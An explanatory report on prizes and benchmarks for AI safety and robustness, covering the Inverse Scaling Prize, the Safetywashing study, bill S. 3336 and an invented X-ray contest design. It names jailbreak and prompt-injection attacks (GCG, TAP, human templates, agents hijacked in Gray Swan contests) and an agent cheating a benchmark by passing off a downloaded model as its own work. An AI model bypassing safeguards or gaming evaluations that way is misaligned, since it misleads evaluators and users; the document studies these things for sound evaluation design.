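Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench measure abilities that people could misuse, so a higher score means more potential for harm as well as technical progress. They are useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but a sponsor shouldn't follow up with a prize for the highest score, because that would pay people to build better hacking tools.

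The US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used Cybench to evaluate leading models, which is the clearest sign of adoption, but they did so before the award, so the prize didn't cause it. SafeBench accepted tests that had already been published, as long as they appeared after the contest opened. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* explains that AgentDojo's makers released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that year, before entries closed. Cybench has 27 authors, who would get less than $2,000 each from an equal split, so the money can hardly have paid for the work. Like the Royal Agricultural Society's medals, which helped to sell ploughs, SafeBench probably did more to publicise good tests than to create them.

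Grants pay for the work more directly. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), Schmidt Sciences, SafeBench's sponsor, announced funding for 27 projects, including work on methods for testing AI systems. The funding averages about $370,000 per project, more than seven times SafeBench's top prize.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually improve as developers train them with more computing power. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, sought tasks on which models get worse as they scale up. Such a task would appeal to a robustness sponsor because nobody could raise the score just by building a larger model.

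McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the contest, which they organised. They offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with answers, results from several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, and an argument for why the task mattered. Reviewers considered six things:

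- the strength of the downward trend
- whether it appeared in different families of models
- the importance of the task
- its novelty
- how well the questions covered the task
- whether the trend reappeared when someone rebuilt the task from its description

An entrant could easily have searched for questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. To guard against this, Anthropic and DeepMind ran the entries on private models that entrants couldn't test. The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of each winning task's questions, because a task with a reversed answer key would also show inverse scaling. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

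The contest received 99 entries over two rounds. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* reports that more than 80 were unique. Eleven won third prizes, one more than planned. The organisers withheld the grand and second prizes, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the model failure it tested would matter in real use. They awarded $55,000 of a possible $250,000.

Entrants also risked the prize money falling through. The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised the prize money, and FTX collapsed two weeks after entries closed. Open Philanthropy paid instead. The Center for AI Safety had announced a forerunner of SafeBench, worth up to $500,000, in *Prizes for ML safety benchmark ideas*. A commenter on the announcement later wrote that the contest had been cancelled, probably for lack of funding. US agencies must have prize money available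 before they announce a contest, which protects entrants from this risk.

### How long the winning tests stayed informative

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. They posted the first version of the paper in November 2022, within weeks of the deadline, and later extended it to all 11 tasks. The table combines their results with those McKenzie and colleagues report for OpenAI's GPT-4.

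| Winning task | What the model must do | PaLM's score as size increased | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Fell, then rose | Not reported |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a different ending | Fell, then rose | Worse than guessing |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Fell | Not reported |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying the command in it | Fell | Not reported |
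| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid logical argument | Fell, then rose | Nearly perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Fell | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Fell, then rose | Not reported |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Fell, then rose | Not reported |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would help answer a question | Fell | Good |
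| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Fell, then rose | Perfect |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Rose | Nearly perfect |

Performance still declined steadily with model size on only four tasks. Giving PaLM one solved example first stopped the steady decline on those four too.

Wei and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that each task contains an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In one NeQA question, the choice is whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. A small model guesses and is right half the time. A medium-sized model uses the fact that beagles are dogs but doesn't process the "not", so it is reliably wrong. A still larger model processes the "not" and answers correctly.

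Because trends can reverse, a downward trend is poor evidence of how the next generation of models will perform. A sponsor that had paid $100,000 for the Hindsight Neglect trend would have seen GPT-4 score 100% on the task a few months later. But a reversal doesn't mean that a task is solved. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still did worse than small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA.

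The Prompt Injection task identified a more lasting problem. McKenzie and colleagues had predicted that this weakness would persist, and attackers were still hijacking agents in Gray Swan's contests years later. But the test was fragile. A commenter on the second-round results found that one version of GPT-3 answered a sample question correctly once the question's last sentence began with a lower-case letter, like the examples before it. The judges had rewarded a rather poor test of an important question. A sponsor may sometimes want to do the same, as long as it also pays someone to improve the test.

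Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems from five common tests. On those 115, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The problems were selected because small models did better on them, so the selection accounts for part of the gap.

### Tests that rise with general capability

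The opposite problem is more common. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

They first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

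Here z₁ is a model's result on the first test, measured in standard deviations above the average model. The weights w₁ to w₁₂ come from principal component analysis, which spreads the models' combined scores out as much as possible. This combined score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. With n models and no ties, if d is the difference between a model's two ranks:

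Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models, listed from most to least capable, rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a safety test. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation can range from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

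The capability score for image classifiers was ordinary ImageNet accuracy. A higher robustness score always means a more robust model, so a negative correlation with capability means more capable models were easier to attack.

| Robustness test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older classifier got wrong | 0.979 |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions written to fool older language models | 0.815 |
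| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typing errors, paraphrases and other changes | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger attacks | 0.458 |
| GCG | Harmful requests followed by strings of text found by automatic search | −0.284 |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside templates that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −0.314 |
| White-box attack on ImageNet | Small pixel changes that follow the model's gradient | −0.418 |
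| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model rewrote to bypass safeguards | −0.428 |

Making questions adversarial didn't necessarily separate robustness from capability. Scores on AdvGLUE's altered questions were slightly more correlated with capability than scores on the original questions, which had a correlation of 0.617.

Models rank almost the same on ImageNet-A as on ordinary ImageNet, so a prize for the highest score would mostly reward general capability, as with ImageNetV2. The case against a prize for ANLI scores is weaker, since a correlation of 0.815 leaves about a third of the variation in rank unexplained. A sponsor could target that unexplained variation by paying for effective robustness, or by giving every team the same model and paying for how much they improve it.

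Ren and colleagues are sceptical of such remedies because researchers tend to drop them. For example, early work on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work returned to metrics that didn't. This is a good argument against relying on researchers to keep using them voluntarily, but it applies less to a prize, since a sponsor can refuse to pay anyone who ignores the rules.

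### Limits of the correlation method

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, the negative correlations of −0.284 and −0.314 could easily have arisen by chance, and the effective sample is even smaller because many of the models were related. A weak model may also seem to resist a harmful request because it can't write a competent answer. The result for the white-box attack comes only from adversarially trained classifiers, so it doesn't describe ordinary ones.

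A high correlation doesn't prove that capability causes robustness, since the companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. A hospital or regulator can still use a test whose scores rise with capability to judge whether a system is reliable enough to use, so the correlation is an argument only against paying for higher scores.

Avoiding capability entirely can create a different problem, as the study's results on calibration show. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common metric, the Brier score, adds up two things, and lower is better:

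Brier score = average squared gap between confidence and accuracy + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

In both terms of the Brier score, accuracy means the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence. Suppose model A is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time. The gap between its confidence and accuracy is zero, and its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model B is always 100% confident and right 95% of the time, so its score is 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05. Lower is better, so B scores better than A, although B is overconfident and A is perfectly calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy, while a metric based on the first term alone correlated at 0.201.

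Ren and colleagues recommend using the first term alone. This isolates calibration, but A would then win even though it doesn't show its user which answers to check. The Shifts Challenge's score avoided that problem by rewarding systems for ranking their errors correctly, but it also rewarded accuracy. A sponsor could use the first term and also require a minimum score for separating right answers from wrong ones.

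Gray Swan's late 2025 contest and other evidence from that year suggest that resistance to attack doesn't simply increase with capability. According to a research summary in the Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena*, the weaknesses exposed by the benchmark from Gray Swan's spring contest were largely independent of model size, so larger models alone were unlikely to fix them. A sponsor should want this kind of test, but this benchmark stayed useful to Anthropic for little more than a year.

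### Judging a proposed test

Judges should first try to pass the test without the skill it is meant to measure. In Modus Tollens, the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The organisers still awarded Modus Tollens a prize, and McKenzie and colleagues later acknowledged the imbalance as a limitation. Judges can run a few such programs in minutes. They can also ask people to take the test, have someone rebuild it from its description, and calculate the correlation between its scores and capability across current models. The newsletter announcing SafeBench's winners doesn't give this correlation for any of them, although one of the judges, Dan Hendrycks, was a co-author of *Safetywashing*.

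A test also needs to be able to measure progress. Nearly all the larger models scored zero on Pattern Match Suppression, so the results couldn't show which of them was closer to succeeding. A test on which the best models already score 95% leaves little room for improvement. Ideally, today's models would get a range of scores well below the human score, and the scoring would be fine enough to register small improvements.

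Test makers can game a contest by choosing examples that support their claim, which is why the Inverse Scaling Prize used private models. After the award, developers can game the test. In 2026 NeurIPS told reviewers of proposed competitions to check for leaked test data, credible baselines, and safeguards against overfitting and manipulation of the judges. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes a test in which agents try to improve a language model. An agent could cheat by downloading a finished model and presenting it as its own work, so a run that the automatic judge flags gets only the original model's score. This works only if the judge catches the cheating, which a sponsor could check before paying by offering a small reward to anyone who gets a high score dishonestly.

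By default, SafeBench required winning tests to be public, which helps other researchers use them but also lets developers train on them. Test makers therefore need a way to produce new questions. AgentDojo lets researchers add tasks and attacks, and QCRI's *SSPBench Safety* describes a test that a program regenerates periodically, using one language model to write harmful requests and another to filter them. This is cheap, but the new questions may share the blind spots of the models that wrote them. Versions may also differ in difficulty, so the maintainers would need to retest some older models.

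This upkeep needs funding, and a one-time prize gives the winners no reason to do it. A sponsor could pay half of the award at the start and the rest a year later, if the winners have issued a new version and the test still separates the best models.

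## The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025

U.S. Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill, S. 3336, on December 3, 2025. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to hold at least one prize competition on adversarial robustness and at least one on interpretability, meaning how well people can understand a model's decisions.

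PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 3336 (119th) Congressional Activities*, still listed the bill in committee in September 2026, with no hearings or amendments. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced a House companion bill that month, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026). Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

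### What the bill would require

S. 3336 defines adversarial robustness as how well a model resists attacks meant to make it produce "incorrect, restricted, or harmful outputs" while staying reliable and protecting privacy. The definition is broad enough to cover both an image classifier that mislabels a stop sign and a chatbot that gives out forbidden instructions. The reliability requirement should rule out a model that refuses every request.

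The robustness competition must aim to develop capable models that can resist attack in at least one "high-impact, high-risk application" in government or industry. The interpretability competition must be relevant to AI products already on sale or in wide use. The bill's definition of interpretability includes understanding how a model's outputs change when its inputs do, so a contest to predict which answers are fragile, like the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, would probably qualify.

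Both competitions would have to start within 270 days of the bill becoming law. The secretary would first consult the Commerce Department, NIST, the National Cyber Director, the National Science Foundation and any industry experts the secretary considers relevant. For the robustness competition, the secretary would also consult agencies familiar with the chosen application. The department could hire outside organisations to design and run the contests.

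The secretary could divide the robustness competition into phases, such as one for written frameworks, one for models and one for red-teaming, and could open each phase to different contestants. When setting the criteria, the secretary would have to consider how far an entry advances broadly applicable principles of robustness and how much it would reduce the risk of attack in important uses. The bill would allow winners to be chosen by a panel of judges or by a ranking of scores. The two methods might produce different winners, because a high score in one application is only indirect evidence of a general principle.

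Within 180 days after the first competition ends, the secretary would report to two congressional committees on what the results mean for both fields, what gaps remain and what Congress should do next. The report could be due before the other competition has finished. It wouldn't have to include any scores, so Congress could receive a general claim of success, like the one that followed GARD.

The bill would authorise $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, the first of which has already ended. That sum covers competitions and the cost of running them, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, describes the money as "some of the first significant federal funding" for basic research on AI security. That claim is hard to accept because the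 Pentagon requested the same amount for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone. The $10 million is also only slightly more than the roughly $9 million that DARPA spent on prizes for the Cyber Grand Challenge.

The timing of the money could matter as much as the total, because agencies must have the prize money before they announce a contest. If Congress provided the $10 million in five equal parts, the department would have only $2 million in the first year for both competitions.

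### What the bill leaves open

S. 3336 doesn't specify a metric or a threat model. The secretary could reward resistance to tiny pixel changes, stickers on road signs or instructions hidden in web pages, and different researchers would probably win in each case. The secretary would also decide whether attackers may see inside the models and whether the test data stays secret.

The secretary would also decide whether to rank entries by average or worst-case accuracy, a choice that would have changed the winner of the 2017 contest between attacks and defences. Other decisions for the secretary would be how to divide the money between the two competitions and between attackers and defenders, and whether to offer one large prize or several small ones.

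There is a good case for keeping the metric out of the law. IARPA had to replace TrojAI's main metric partway through the programme, which would have been much harder if Congress had written it into a statute. Without choosing a metric, Congress could still require the department to publish its threat model, keep some test data secret, report worst-case results and release every finalist's scores. Existing law requires an agency to announce how it will choose a winner, but a panel's judgement would satisfy that rule.

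The bill also covers only robustness to attacks, not robustness to changes in environment, such as a new scanner that confuses a diagnostic system. The department could therefore meet every requirement without testing a model in more than one environment, although comparing systems across environments was central to Whittlestone and Clark's plan. The secretary could still choose to include such tests, since the bill calls for models that stay reliable in the circumstances an application requires.

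The 270-day deadline is tight for a contest that needs secret data from many places. The department could meet it by opening with the framework phase, in which researchers propose threat models and tests, and collecting the data in the meantime. NIST similarly began its differential privacy contests with concept papers. Starting with the framework phase would also let the department pay for a better metric before it pays for higher scores.

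Foreign teams could not win prize money in either competition. Both would fall under the general federal prize law, which restricts prizes to US citizens and permanent residents and to private organisations that are incorporated and mainly based in the United States. Under these rules, the Tsinghua University team that won all three tracks in 2017 would not have been eligible.

### Other proposals in Washington

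The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA. This led to AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation. DARPA (2026) reports that a workshop in January 2026 brought together eight leading AI companies and military AI officials. The programme then published a list of research challenges. NSF says the robustness part lays the scientific foundations for AI that keeps working when "a thinking adversary" deliberately attacks it. Like S. 3336, this part leaves out accidental shifts. AI Forge is a research programme rather than a prize competition, so it could supply the basic research that prizes rarely support.

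The plan also asked the Defense Department to work with other agencies, including Homeland Security, on AI hackathons, which Breaking Defense describes as open invitations to outside experts. There is less public evidence of what became of this idea. In June 2026, a group of House members proposed requiring a hackathon by law.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes a proposal for testing AI systems. The Energy Department and NIST would set up testbeds, write automated tests that others can repeat, and hold a hackathon to look for security weaknesses. Companies could volunteer their models for testing, but the government couldn't publish information that a company had marked as confidential. Buyers might therefore learn how models perform as a group without being able to compare individual models.

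The draft also includes a wider AI prize programme, in which robustness against foreign adversaries is an optional goal. More unusually, the draft would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, study whether the same technology would have appeared without a prize, and whether a grant or contract would have produced it. Few prize competitions have been properly evaluated, so this study might be more useful than another contest.

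In February 2026, senators introduced the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, under which the National Science Foundation would award at least $1 million to each prize winner, and at least $10 million for work on cancer. Robustness appears in the last of the bill's 16 categories, and the foundation could choose others. The bill provides no new money but allows the foundation to accept contributions. The $1 million minimum also rules out small awards like those that attracted inventors to English farm shows.

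| | Would it have to address robustness? | Would the agency have to publish success metrics? | Money | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3336 | Yes, but only to attacks | No, only how it will choose the winner | $10 million authorised for two competitions | House companion, September 2026 |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | No, it is one option | Yes | No new money | In committee, September 2026 |
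| Prize programme in the Great American AI Act | No, it is one option | Yes | No sum set | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Forge | Yes, but only to attacks | Doesn't apply | Research programme without a prize | List of research challenges, June 2026 |

The prize proposals have moved slowly, although Congress is working on AI security. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a separate AI security bill by 29 votes to 0. Later that month two Republicans introduced a stand-alone bill for an AI prize programme that the White House science office would run. LegiScan's *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* lists no action on the bill beyond its referral to the same committee.

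### An illustration: reading X-rays in unfamiliar hospitals

The following design shows how the department could spend half of the $10 million on a contest that covers both attacks and accidental shifts. Every hospital, cost and score in it is invented. Entrants build software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Homeland Security might prefer software that screens luggage, and the same design would work with airports in place of hospitals.

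The organisers recruit 20 hospitals and divide them into four groups:

| Group | Hospitals | Images from each | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 10 | 3,000 released, 400 secret | Teams train on the released images; the secret ones measure ordinary accuracy |
| Leaderboard | 2 | 2,000, all secret | Teams get feedback during the contest |
| Final | 6 | 2,000, all secret | The organisers look for each system's worst hospital |
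| Reserve | 2 | 2,000, all secret | The organisers check the result six months later |

The six final hospitals should differ from the practice hospitals in ways that matter to users. One might use a scanner brand that none of the practice hospitals has, and another might take most of its X-rays at the bedside with portable machines. One panel of radiologists labels the images from all 20 hospitals, so differences in how hospitals define a collapsed lung can't change the right answers. Half of the images show a collapsed lung, so guessing scores 50%.

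Before announcing the contest, the organisers check that entrants can do well. They train an ordinary model on the practice images, and it scores 93% in familiar hospitals but 68% in the worst of the final six. That drop is realistic, since ordinary models in WILDS lost 23 points at a new hospital. The organisers then train a second model with some images from the final hospitals included, and it scores 86% in the same worst hospital. The shift therefore lowers the score there by 18 points, which entrants can try to recover. If the second model had also scored about 68%, the organisers would need to replace the hospital.

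Teams may train on any data they disclose, and they submit programs that the organisers run. To qualify, a system must reach 88% on the secret images from the practice hospitals. This minimum excludes systems that do equally badly everywhere, such as a program that calls every lung healthy.

The organisers rank the qualifying systems by accuracy at the final hospital where each performs worst, and the top four enter a three-month attack phase. Attackers receive the code and trained models. They alter 1,200 images, 200 from each final hospital, and may change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. They may also rotate or brighten an image slightly, by giving instructions that the organisers' program carries out. A computer can check these limits, so the organisers don't need to pay doctors to judge thousands of altered images. A real attacker would have more options. For example,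 someone trying to defraud an insurer could send in another patient's X-ray, but no classifier could detect that.

An altered image counts as correct only if the system withstands every attack on it. The final score is:

Final score = (accuracy in the worst hospital + accuracy under attack) / 2

Five teams enter the final test. All figures are percentages except the final score.

| Team | Ordinary accuracy | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 | Hospital 6 | Average of six | Worst of six | Under attack | Final score |
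|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 94 | 92 | 71 | 93 | 90 | 91 | 88.5 | 71 | 20 | 45.5 |
| B | 92 | 90 | 88 | 82 | 89 | 86 | 87 | 87 | 82 | 58 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 87 | 88 | 85 | 87 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 83 | 49 | 66 |
| D | 86 | 85 | 86 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 | 84 | Not tested | None |
| E | 93 | 91 | 77 | 88 | 90 | 87 | 89 | 87 | 77 | 53 | 65 |

B wins, but three other teams could have won under different rules. A has the best average across the six hospitals. D has the best accuracy in its worst hospital, but its ordinary accuracy is below the minimum. Among the teams that qualified, C would have won if the organisers had left out the attack phase.

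C leads B by only one point in the worst hospital. With 2,000 images per hospital, chance commonly shifts each of those scores by about 0.8 points, so C may not really be better. B's four-point lead in the final score is more than three times what chance would typically produce. That lead also doesn't depend much on the formula, since B wins whenever accuracy under attack makes up more than a tenth of the score.

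Attackers share $100,000 for each finalist, divided equally among the images they break. If several attackers break the same image, they split its share. A's system was right on about 1,062 of the 1,200 images before the attacks and 240 after, so attackers broke about 822 and earned $122 for each. They broke about 348 of B's and earned $287 for each. Attackers therefore earn more per image for breaking a strong system, an incentive the 2017 scoring lacked. A finalist may attack its rivals but earns nothing for breaking its own system.

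The teams and attackers receive half of the $5 million, in stages:

| Month | Event | To teams | To attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Judges choose the 12 best written plans | $50,000 each | None |
| 16 | The hospital test selects four finalists | $100,000 each | None |
| 19 | The attack phase ends | $250,000, $150,000 and $100,000 for the top three | $400,000 |
| 25 | Later checks end | The same amounts again, by the revised ranking | $100,000 |

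The first payments work like small grants, but S. 3336 would let the department award them as prizes in a framework phase. People who don't receive this money may still enter a system.

The last payment protects the sponsor against a defence that fails after the contest. The organisers publish the finalists' code in month 19, and for six months anyone may submit a stronger attack. They also test the finalists in the two reserve hospitals and recalculate each team's worst result across all eight hospitals. Suppose B scores 84% and 80% in the reserve hospitals, C scores 85% and 81%, and new attacks lower B to 54% and C to 47%. B's revised score is (80 + 54) / 2 = 67 and C's is (81 + 47) / 2 = 64, so B also receives the second half of the first prize. C would have received it if it had overtaken B.

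The other half of the budget pays for testing and administration:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with hospitals and removal of patients' details | 20 × $45,000 | $900,000 |
| Labels for released images, one radiologist each | 30,000 × $5 | $150,000 |
| Labels for secret images, three radiologists each | 24,000 × $15 | $360,000 |
| Computing | Fixed sum | $300,000 |
| Staff and administration | Fixed sum | $790,000 |
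| Total | | $2,500,000 |

The number of hospitals limits the test more than the number of images does. Using 500 images from each final hospital instead of 2,000 would save the sponsor $135,000, enough to add two more hospitals with 500 images each. Luck would then commonly move each hospital's score by about 1.7 points instead of 0.8, so the organisers would need a wider lead to be confident in the winner. But they would test each system in eight unfamiliar hospitals instead of six, and would be more likely to find one where it fails.
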